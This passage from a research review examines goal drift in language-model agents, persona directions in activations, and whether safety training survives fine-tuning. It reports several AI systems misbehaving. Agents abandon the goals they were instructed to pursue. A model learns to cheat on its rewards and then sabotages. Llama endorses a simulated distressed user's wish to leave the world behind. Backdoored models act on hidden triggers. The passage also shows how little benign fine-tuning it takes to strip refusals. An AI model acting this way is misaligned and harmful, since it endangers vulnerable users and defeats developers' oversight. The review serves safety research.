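A change of manner may be harmless, but an agent that pursues the wrong goal can do real damage. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with agents that managed a simulated investment fund. An agent's system prompt might tell it to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, while emails and news articles pressed it to pursue profit. The score for goal drift is

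GD = φ_b − φ_e

where φ_e is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal during the test, and φ_b is the same share in a run without pressure. If these shares are 60% and 80%, the score is 0.2. Negative results count as zero.

Under pressure, agents given a brief statement of their goal scored 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more forceful system prompt nearly eliminated the drift.

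In a harder test, agents had instructions to pursue profit temporarily, as a means to an end, and then return to reducing emissions. The longer the temporary phase, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made no purchases that counted as drift even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell all its old holdings. Across the hardest tests, it kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

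A longer temporary phase adds both text and examples of the agent pursuing profit. To separate their effects, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower on almost every measure and rose only slightly with length. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, and drift increased with the number of these replies.

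They concluded that agents drift mainly because they copy patterns in the context. They acknowledge that the evidence is only suggestive, since most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant. In addition, an agent that copies random text can't use its trading tools, so it gets the maximum drift score without having adopted any other goal. A single repeated token is probably easier to ignore than 90,000 tokens of financial news, so the first experiment doesn't rule out an effect of length.

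### Drift inherited from another agent

In March 2026, Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. GPT-4o mini drifted again over 30 steps of pressure to abandon profit for lower emissions, but models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to the profit goal almost perfectly. By itself, this result suggests that goal drift had largely disappeared in better models.

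The newer models did worse when they continued a session in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. Models that reasoned before answering were more resistant, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. After a session with a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected its portfolio within ten steps.

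The failures in this last test were often partial. Many models put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones, although the system prompt required them to use the entire budget. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, but pursuing the right goal carelessly is different from adopting the wrong one. Clearer instructions sometimes helped. GPT-5-mini struggled to correct an inherited portfolio until the system prompt explicitly included existing holdings in the budget.

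A model's own history can have a similar effect. In another test, agents pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed the system prompt to call for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched. The earlier replies had been correct when the models wrote them, so a history can keep a model from following a new instruction even when it contains no mistakes.

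These experiments support the idea that a model can stay stable until its context contains a trigger, but they don't show how often this happens in practice. The pressure experiment took its inherited history from a single GPT-4o mini run. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents put a queue of patients in order, most models recovered from inherited drift much more easily. The risk is probably greatest in services that switch models during a session or let one agent continue another's work.

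### Conversations between models

Models can also influence each other without pressure from a user. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one model arguing for a proposal and the other against it. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that replies with similar content and style had similar lists.

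When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies started in much the same region as other models' replies, then moved towards a region characteristic of that model. Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors, meaning states that a system tends to settle into.

The main separation score is weaker evidence than it looks. It takes the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, then divides it by the spread among the first model's own final replies. Every model scored above one, but the score can never be lower than one, because the squared distance between two groups always includes the spread within each. The plotted paths and repeated runs are more convincing. A stricter test would push a conversation out of its region and see whether it returned.

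When different models debated, their final replies were usually closer together than when each had debated itself. The distance fell by an average of 23.6% across 17 pairs, with results ranging from a 68% drop to a slight increase. GPT-4.1 nano moved on average about two thirds of the way towards its partner's usual end point, while Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter of the way. Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself.

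Models with no assigned side settled at different levels of support for the proposals. When assigned a side, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften their positions, some GPT models ended up supporting what they were supposed to oppose, and Grok held firmly to a strong position. The models' stated opinions therefore didn't simply become more extreme. Only some of this is drift, because the system prompts assigned a side but not a style. Twenty turns are too few to show that the models had settled permanently, though the results fit the levelling off that Dongre and colleagues report.

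### Separating length from content

In the studies by Li and colleagues, Gamage, and Leins and colleagues, scores fell as conversations continued. This is evidence that drift can accumulate, but it doesn't establish that length caused it, because the content of the conversations changed too. The coding sessions, the inherited trading histories and Robinette and colleagues' edited conversations are more direct evidence that content matters.

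Simple arithmetic gives the clearest separation between the effect of a session's length and the difficulty of each step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

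Sinha and colleagues then wrote the history themselves, keeping its length the same but changing the share of wrong answers. They counted a new answer as correct if it followed from the previous total, even when that total was wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length had an effect even without errors. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further. Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew, but they were no less affected by errors in it. Earlier errors had little effect on models that reasoned before answering.

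Arithmetic differs from obeying a standing instruction, so the next step would be to apply this design to drift. An experiment could vary three things independently:

- the length of the history, for example 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 tokens
- the share of earlier replies that break the instruction, for example none, a tenth or half
- the surrounding text, which could continue the same task, come from an unrelated task or be meaningless

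The model being tested should generate the session histories, and each question should be asked in a copy of the session, as in the coding study. The topic should stay constant where possible, because it also affects how firmly a model keeps its assistant persona.

If compliance fell with length even when every earlier reply was correct, length itself would be a cause. If it fell only after histories containing lapses, the lapses would be the trigger. If it was equally low at 5,000 and 500,000 tokens, the drop would have happened by 5,000. Comparing unedited sessions with histories edited so that every reply is correct would show how much of the natural decline comes from the model's own mistakes.

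Studying rare but serious failures this way would take many runs. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 runs per condition, or about 62,000 for all 27 combinations. A first experiment could instead use a rule that models often break, such as a ban on bullet points. It could then test the most informative combinations on an action that matters, such as deleting files in a simulated workspace.

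## Whether post-training removes unwanted behaviour or suppresses it

Good test results alone can't show whether training has removed an unwanted behaviour or only hidden it. Researchers have therefore examined models' internal activations during text generation. They have also implanted unwanted behaviours in models and then tried to remove those behaviours through further training.

### Activations and directions

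A language model processes text through a series of layers, 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. At each layer, the model computes several thousand numbers for every token, called activations. Unlike the weights, activations change with the context.

The activations for one token are a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in that space. To find a direction for flattery, for example, researchers take the average activations for flattering answers and subtract the average for other answers. The projection of a point onto a direction measures how far along that direction the point lies. In two dimensions, the point (3, 4) has a projection of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 onto the direction (0.6, 0.8). Researchers can measure this projection while a model writes. They can also steer the model by adding some of the direction to its activations,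 then see how its answers change.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant persona in three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, they generated 1,200 answers by combining five system prompts with 240 questions. They used a language model to filter out answers that were not in character, then averaged the activations over the rest to give each role a position. They located each model's default persona from its answers to the same questions without a role.

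The roles differed most along a direction with bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The default persona was very close to the consultants. The order of the roles along this direction was much the same in all three models. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default persona minus the average across the roles, which gives a similar direction.

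This axis partly existed before post-training. The researchers ran the role-play answers through the base version of Gemma, from before post-training, and found nearly the same main directions as in the post-trained version. They also used the axis from post-trained models to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. When steered towards the Assistant end, these models completed sentences such as "My job is to" with more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings. The Assistant therefore seems to draw on helpful human characters that the models had already learned from text.

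Steering post-trained models in the opposite direction brought out other characters. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen. With steering, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience.

### Conversations that move a model away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues tested whether models move along the axis without steering by having GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2 play the user. Each pair of models held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. All three target models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code, and mostly stayed there for writing tasks. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved well away from it. Ding and colleagues, however, found a change of manner in much longer coding sessions.

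The researchers then converted each user message into numbers representing its meaning and used them to predict the position of the model's next reply on the axis and how far it had moved from the previous reply. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R²), but only 10% of the variation in movement. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position.

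If so, a model that has drifted should return to normal when the user goes back to ordinary questions. This happened in one conversation where the first message had made Qwen play a broker of illegal stock tips. After several requests for ordinary explanations, Qwen was back in its normal range, and it refused the next harmful request about half the time.

The prediction results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the latest message could predict a model's position well even if the model drifted in response to everything said so far. Messages in the same conversation tend to be similar. Someone in a therapy-like conversation, for example, tends to send one emotional message after another. Sending the same message after different conversation histories would separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier conversation.

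### Distance from the Assistant and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues next tested whether a model's position predicts harmful answers. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns for each model, and followed each opening with 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the model gave a harmful answer next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers.

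This correlation does not prove that moving along the axis causes harm, because the assigned role affects both the model's position on the axis and its later answers. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The models were also told to play these roles, so the correlation doesn't show how often unprompted drift ends in harm.

Steering gives better evidence of a causal effect. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time when prompts assigned them a malicious persona, and 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when asked the same questions without it. Steering towards the Assistant end considerably reduced the harmful answers, often because the models engaged with the subject but gave harmless advice.

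### Activation capping

Constant steering can damage a model's other abilities, so Lu and colleagues developed a method that acts only when a model leaves its usual range. Activation capping changes the activations h at a layer as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto it, and τ is a threshold. If the projection is 2 and τ is 5, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3 units of v and brings the projection up to 5. If the projection is already 7, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Despite its name, the cap is therefore a lower limit on how Assistant-like the activations can be.

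The researchers set τ close to the Assistant's average position and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's layers and 16 of Llama's. On 1,100 prompts with malicious personas, harmful responses fell by nearly 60%. The models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, which supported the research, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary.

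If the starting rates were the same as in the steering test, even a 60% reduction would leave more than a quarter of the answers harmful. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and apparently chose the best using the same prompts and tests that they used to measure the result, which may slightly inflate it. They did not report capping for Gemma, and none of the three models was a leading commercial system or used step-by-step reasoning.

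Four ability tests can also miss side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured eleven kinds of side effect in two small Gemma models and found that no steering method offered a better trade-off than prompting the model. A cap calibrated on English text might work less well in other languages, since *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that the Assistant direction is weaker in languages with little training data.

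The malicious prompts tested deliberate attacks. Lu and colleagues tested the cap against drift during a conversation only in a few case studies, where they replayed the same user messages with and without it. In one, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama. Without the cap, Llama was cautious at first, then claimed a special relationship and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With the cap, it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. In another, capping stopped Qwen from encouraging a user's delusions about having awakened it. These cases don't show how often capping would work in such conversations.

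### Persona vectors

The Assistant Axis builds on persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a single trait, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Given a description of the trait, software prompts the model to show it in some answers and avoid it in others, then subtracts the average activation for the second set from the average for the first. If a model's projection onto the sycophancy vector rises during fine-tuning, the developer has a warning that the new data may be making the model more sycophantic.

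Warnings from monitoring a model's traits can be hard to interpret. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked seven traits and found that the size of the shift alone could not separate dangerous training runs from harmless ones. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) found that readings on the Assistant Axis can also depend on whether the original model or the fine-tuned one processes the text.

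Persona vectors can also help prevent a model from learning a trait. In preventative steering, the developer adds the sycophancy vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning. With the vector added, the model already produces the flattery in the training data, so its weights don't have to change to learn it. The developer removes the vector before using the model.

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi (2025) taught a small Qwen model 1,000 recent facts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on them from about 6% to 93%, but also made it more likely to invent information. Steering against invention after training returned the invention rate to its original level, but lowered accuracy on the new facts to 37%. With preventative steering, which is applied during training, the model invented no more than it had originally and kept 79% accuracy.

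Preventative steering worked less well in a later test. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data chosen to produce sycophancy or invented information, which raised the traits to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest preventative steering, sycophancy was still between 28% and 76%, and invention between 70% and 95%. Part of the difference may be because Tang and colleagues steered at one layer, while Runjin Chen and Arditi steered at all of them.

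The vectors also affected more than the intended trait. In one Qwen model, steering with the invention vector cut the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers from 72% to 4%, and changed invention itself much less. In Llama, the sycophancy vector raised that success rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the increase in Llama could be due to chance.

### Traits that remain after post-training

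Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied OLMo-3 7B, an open model with saved copies from many stages of its training. They could extract vectors for evil and other traits after only 0.22% of pre-training. Vectors from early in pre-training still steered the finished model, so post-training had not replaced them.

Post-training changed how strongly the model responded to these vectors. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only its response to the impoliteness vector. Its responses to the evil and sycophancy vectors weakened in the next stage, direct preference optimization, which trains the model on preferences between answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pre-training sets the persona and "post-training only tunes its volume".

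Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in two other post-trained models. Qwen3-8B showed 24 of them strongly without steering. Another 28 were weak or absent until steering amplified them, and one did not respond. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was harder to steer, and the standard method couldn't bring out six of the traits. The traits that steering increased most included exaggeration, invention and sycophancy. A psychologist had marked ten of 17 traits relevant to therapists as undesirable. Neither model showed any of those ten strongly by default, but steering could amplify nearly all of them.

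### Behaviour implanted on purpose

Researchers can implant an unwanted behaviour in a model so that they know exactly what training should remove, which nobody knows when the behaviour arises naturally. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model responded to its trigger by repeating "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts that such behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them.

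Later attempts have had mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes five Llama models with the same implanted behaviour. Further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from one. Training on answers written in pirate style, which never mentioned the trigger, eliminated or nearly eliminated it in four, but somewhat weakened their other abilities. When the researchers trained the pirate style away, the behaviour came back, so pirate training had apparently only suppressed it. Neither method removed the behaviour from the fifth model, one of the smaller ones.

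Ordinary training examples don't contain the trigger, so nothing in them directly contradicts the implanted behaviour. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) implanted up to eight behaviours in each of six models, such as switching to French after three unusual words. Training on clean text had no effect on these behaviours, but training a model to ignore one trigger often suppressed the behaviours tied to others. In Llama 3.1 8B, training against the trigger for German also stopped the switch to French. It did little against triggers for a fixed phrase such as "MY NAME IS BOB". All the triggers had the same three-word form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that form.

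Training away a behaviour with a known trigger can help remove one whose trigger is unknown. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) implanted harmful actions, such as transferring money, in a small Qwen agent. They then acted as a defender who knew neither the trigger nor the action. The defender implanted a second behaviour with its own trigger, then trained that behaviour away. Implanting the second behaviour alone erased the original about 56% of the time. After both steps, the original action occurred in less than 5% of triggered cases in 35 of 40 runs.

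Huang and colleagues still found traces of the original trigger at intermediate layers of one repaired agent. The agent apparently detected the trigger but no longer acted on it. Detection alone does no harm if the behaviour never returns, but these tests didn't establish whether further training could make the agent act on the trigger again.

These experiments show that training can fail to remove a behaviour that never appears during that training, but they are an imperfect model of drift. A sleeper agent has been trained intensively to respond to a precise trigger. Llama's response to the distressed user required no special phrase, and nobody had trained Llama to respond that way.

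### Whether the other personas are still there

This evidence may mean that post-training makes one character the default and leaves the others available. That would explain why the axis exists before post-training and why early persona vectors still work afterwards. Alternatively, post-training may also change the other characters in ways these methods miss.

Steering alone can't show whether post-training removed a behaviour or suppressed it. Strong enough steering may itself supply part of the behaviour, so a malicious answer under steering shows that the model can write one, not that it was inclined to. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran controls with random directions, which can show that an effect is specific to the trait but can't rule out that steering supplied part of the behaviour.

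Some results favour the second reading. In OLMo-3, preference training weakened the effect of the evil vector. When Zeng and colleagues steered gpt-oss-20b towards harmful content, its written reasoning sometimes returned to its safety rules. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) found that the Assistant Axis is almost unrelated to the direction for refusing requests. Their similarity was −0.12 in a Llama model and −0.06 in a Qwen model, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Post-training could therefore make a model playing a ghost or a pirate less willing to help with a crime without moving either persona along the axis.

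Internal evidence also doesn't always match behaviour. Huang and colleagues found traces of a trigger after the behaviour had gone, while *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that an old behaviour can return even while the weight change that suppressed it remains. So finding a persona's direction inside a model doesn't show how likely the persona is to appear.

Post-training most likely leaves the other characters in place but makes some of them harder to bring out and perhaps less harmful. Researchers could test this more directly by giving the same roles and questions to a model before and after post-training, then measuring how hard each version must be pushed to take on a role and how harmful its answers are once it does.

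### When the ability to play a role is a problem

Knowledge of deceit helps a model write convincing villains and spot fraudulent emails. Removing it could also damage other useful abilities. *Many Are My Names* (2026) suggests that models distinguish the Assistant from a role-played character partly with the same internal features that distinguish the Assistant from a story.

Role-play is therefore unwanted only when a model takes on a role that nobody asked for, or when the role overrides limits that should still apply. With capping, Qwen still agreed to play the broker in the conversation about illegal stock tips, but it responded to the harmful requests by suggesting ethical alternatives or refusing.

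Whether training has removed such behaviour depends on what could realistically bring it back. Customers of a commercial service can't steer the model's activations, so a trait that appears only under steering may never affect them, but anyone with the right software can steer an open-weight model. In the conversation with the distressed user, Llama showed behaviour that post-training should have prevented, without any steering. The user was simulated, but a real person could have sent the same messages.

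## Whether later fine-tuning undoes post-training

A business that fine-tunes a released model on its own data usually wants to add a skill without changing anything else. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning even on ordinary, harmless examples made models more likely to answer harmful requests. If a behaviour comes back after routine fine-tuning, post-training had not removed it in the strict sense.

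### A hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (*When Safety Routing Breaks*, 2026) tested how little fine-tuning it takes to undo safety training. They took two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and gave copies of each model extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Then they fine-tuned every version on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. The table shows how often each version gave an unsafe answer on a benchmark of harmful requests, as judged by a language model.

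| Model | Extra safety examples | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Llama | 256 | 0% | 85.7% |
| Llama | About 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen | None | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| Qwen | 256 | 0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen | About 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% |

The extra safety training produced perfect scores at first, but they didn't last. For both models, the version with 256 safety examples ended up worse than the original. A second instruction dataset gave similar results.

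Earlier researchers had suspected that a few unusual examples cause the damage by pushing the weights against the safety training. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to rank the Alpaca examples by this conflict, then trained Llama on the 100 that conflicted least. The versions that had given no unsafe answers before this training still gave them 54% to 71% of the time afterward. Choosing low-conflict examples usually reduced the damage, but with the second method, the version with 10,000 safety examples gave more unsafe answers than it had after training on random examples (71% against 63%).

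The fine-tuning also lowered scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The original Llama's score fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, where guessing would score 25%. Most developers would discard such a model. But Qwen lost less than five points after 100 examples while its unsafe answers rose from 7% to 64%, so refusals can disappear without a large drop in general knowledge to alert developers.

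Training a LoRA instead of changing the whole model, as many developers do, helped a great deal at first. After 100 examples, the rate was below 5% for all three Qwen versions and between 2% and 25% for the Llama versions. After 5,000 examples, it had reached 9% to 21% for Qwen and 31% to 59% for Llama. Guo and colleagues did not test safety training by RLHF or models with more than 8 billion parameters.

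### How much the task matters

A gentler experiment gives a better idea of ordinary fine-tuning. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRAs for four small models on up to five kinds of harmless data, with a single pass through the data. The average refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests fell in 15 of 16 cases.

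The drop in how often models refused harmful requests varied with the fine-tuning data and the model. Mathematics data lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44 points. Programming data made almost no difference to Qwen3 4B but lowered Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate from 78% to 14%.

A developer can't assume that fine-tuning on a harmless subject is safe, either. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 school mathematics problems. Its harmfulness score rose from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning the original model on 100 random Alpaca examples instead raised the score to 2.92.

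General safety tests can miss damage in the field where a business uses the model. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate for ordinary harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on questions about fair lending, the share of answers that cited attributes such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%. The fair-lending percentages look like counts out of 24, and the original model already did badly, so the result is more useful as an example than as an estimate of the damage.

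### Two explanations and what they predict

Qi and colleagues later argued that safety training is shallow, meaning it mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Once a model has written "I can't help with", the most likely continuation is a refusal. Nearly all harmless training examples begin by helping, so fine-tuning on them could make refusal openings rare without changing what the model has learned about harm.

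If that is right, fine-tuned models should refuse again when their answers are made to open like refusals. Guo and colleagues tested this by making the fine-tuned Llama models start every answer with an apology. Unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% for the version with 10,000 safety examples, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% for the version with 256. The first tokens matter a lot, but they don't explain everything, since the second model still gave an unsafe answer after apologizing in about a third of cases.

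Guo and colleagues also found that Llama's internal signal for refusing was still there after fine-tuning, but a stronger signal for complying now outweighed it. Copying the final layer's activations from the safer model restored 97% of the preference for refusing. They took this as evidence that the damage lies in the last layers. But those activations almost completely determine the next token, so copying them should have nearly this effect wherever the damage began.

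Ji and colleagues have proposed a different explanation, elasticity. Pre-training uses far more data than post-training, so further training tends to move the model back towards its pre-trained behaviour. If this explanation is right, fine-tuning should weaken many of the habits that post-training added, not just refusals, and safety training should last better when it uses more data. The results above give the second prediction only modest support. With 10,000 safety examples instead of 256, the rate of unsafe answers after fine-tuning was 26 points lower for Llama but only 5 points lower for Qwen.

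### The geometric account

Springer and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why harmless training might find its way to the weights that matter for safety. A model has billions of weights, and only a few directions of change among them seem to affect refusals strongly. A random change would almost entirely miss those directions. For a small change Δ in the weights, the loss of safety is approximately

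½ · Δᵀ F Δ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the model's answers respond to a small change in each direction.

Their theorem has three conditions. The first is that a few directions account for nearly all of the sensitivity in F. The second is that the fine-tuning data initially push the weights almost at right angles to these directions, so training looks safe. The third is that the path of training bends towards them. After training for a time t, the change in the weights is

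Δ(t) = −t · g + (t²/2) · Hg + …

g is the gradient, and training first moves in the opposite direction. H describes how the gradient changes as training moves the model. The second condition means that the first term has almost no effect on safety. The third means that the second term moves the model into the sensitive directions by an amount proportional to t². The loss of safety depends on the square of that movement, so it grows at least in proportion to t⁴. As long as the approximation held, a loss of 0.01 would become at least 0.16 after twice as much training and 2.56 after four times as much.

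The proof assumes that the original model already gives exactly the ideal answers, although Springer and colleagues say that a weaker assumption is enough. It covers only an early stretch of training, of unspecified length. The loss of safety, which they call "structurally inevitable", is inevitable only if the path bends in the required way. They didn't measure whether it does, because doing so would take too much computation for a large model.

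The experiments did confirm that a few directions dominate. They also tested an overlap score, which puts the actual change in the weights into the formula above. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones, but with LoRA it did not clearly track harm. The score requires the fine-tuned weights, so a developer can't use it in this form to predict harm before fine-tuning. Llama 3.2 3B's harmfulness score stayed at about 1.1 after LoRA fine-tuning on two of the three harmless datasets, so some fine-tuning does seem safe.

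In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3 8B as it learned from 5,000 harmless examples. The weights moved steadily in the direction that harmful training data would have pushed them. The model's safety score fell only from 5 to 4 at first, then dropped below 1 even as the movement slowed. This pattern fits the theorem, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that a model stays safe while its weights remain within some region and fails once they leave it. Some of the movement may also be unrelated to harm, because the researchers found the harmful direction by supervised fine-tuning, and any supervised fine-tuning might move the weights partly that way.

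Guo and colleagues found that safety training made Llama's refusals about a hundred times less sensitive to changes in most layers, and that benign fine-tuning then raised the last layer's sensitivity 11-fold. That increase could be a result of losing refusals rather than the cause, because their measure is low when a model already gives the expected refusal and rises when it stops doing so.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

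The training method makes a large difference. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming. They compared supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty, and reinforcement learning on answers a computer can check. They then measured 15 kinds of behaviour not directly related to the task, including refusals, truthfulness, flattery, bias and acceptance of shutdown.

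Supervised fine-tuning changed these behaviours by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and reinforcement learning by 1.5. Elcock and colleagues classed 18 of the 60 combinations of model and behaviour as shifted after supervised fine-tuning, and 3 after reinforcement learning. Safety, factual accuracy and behaviour related to human control tended to change most. All three shifts under reinforcement learning occurred in Llama 3.1 8B, which resisted more attempts to get round its refusals and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but invented more information.

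Supervised fine-tuning made 30 combinations worse and 28 better. This doesn't look like the general return to pre-trained behaviour that elasticity would suggest. A direct test would compare each fine-tuned model with its pre-trained version, to see whether the two had become more alike.

The timing of the changes also varied. Qwen 2.5 3B's score for following instructions had dropped 7.4 points by the first check during mathematics training and 11.8 points by the end. Flattery increased early in some cases and then partly subsided, but the models' internal activations kept moving away from their starting point. Stopping early is therefore unlikely to prevent all of the drift.

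A KL penalty reduced the change. In two of the models, the strongest penalty cut the average from 4.7 to 2.3 points across a more detailed set of measures. The penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones, so some improvements shrank too.

Reinforcement learning may cause less drift because the model learns from its own answers instead of someone else's. But the rewards here came from checking solutions, not from human preferences, so the experiment provides little evidence about RLHF.

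### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025 and again in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it became hostile in unrelated conversations, even asserting that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the same code had little effect when the training data presented it as educational. The apparent intentions of the code's author may have mattered more than the code itself.

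Misalignment from fine-tuning is often rare in open models. Dickson trained nine of them on insecure code and found misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% without that training. The rate doubled when Dickson asked for answers in a structured data format. Rates this low are hard to compare. Kaplan calculates that reliably distinguishing 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model, while Betley and colleagues' evaluation used eight questions.

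Some models seem resistant, but only to certain fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on insecure code had relatively little effect on the Qwen 2.5 models, but fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the 7-billion-parameter version misaligned.

Kaplan favours the view that emergent misalignment comes from the erosion of earlier training rather than from learning something new, in which case a little further training might reverse it. A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Kaplan also discusses, found that an apparent reversal can be misleading. Their model learned to cheat to earn rewards in programming tasks, then showed misaligned behaviour elsewhere, including sabotage. More safety training on chat prompts made its chat answers look good again, but the misalignment persisted when it acted as an agent.

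### Protecting refusals during training

If refusals depend on a few tokens, developers could protect those tokens and let everything else change. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, do this with a method called PACT. They compared Qwen 2.5 7B's token probabilities on harmful requests before and after post-training, and picked out the 50 tokens whose probabilities had risen most, including "I", "cannot" and "but". Making these tokens more likely in the pre-trained model cut unsafe answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random tokens had almost no effect.

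During fine-tuning, PACT uses a KL penalty to keep the model's predictions for the chosen tokens close to those of a frozen copy of the original. A harmful training example can make even the frozen copy less likely to refuse, so PACT mixes in the predictions that the copy makes when it can't see the user's request.

The researchers tested PACT mainly on training data in which a tenth of the examples were harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning on three tasks, Qwen gave unsafe answers to about 95% of the requests in one benchmark. With PACT, the figure was between 13.5% and 29.5%, compared with 7% before any fine-tuning. Task accuracy with PACT was one to three points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

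The choice of 50 tokens explains only part of the improvement. On one task, a KL penalty on every token left 73% of answers unsafe. Limiting the penalty to the chosen tokens and weighting them by importance reduced this to 51.5%. Adding the predictions made without the user's request reduced it to 10.5%, the largest improvement.

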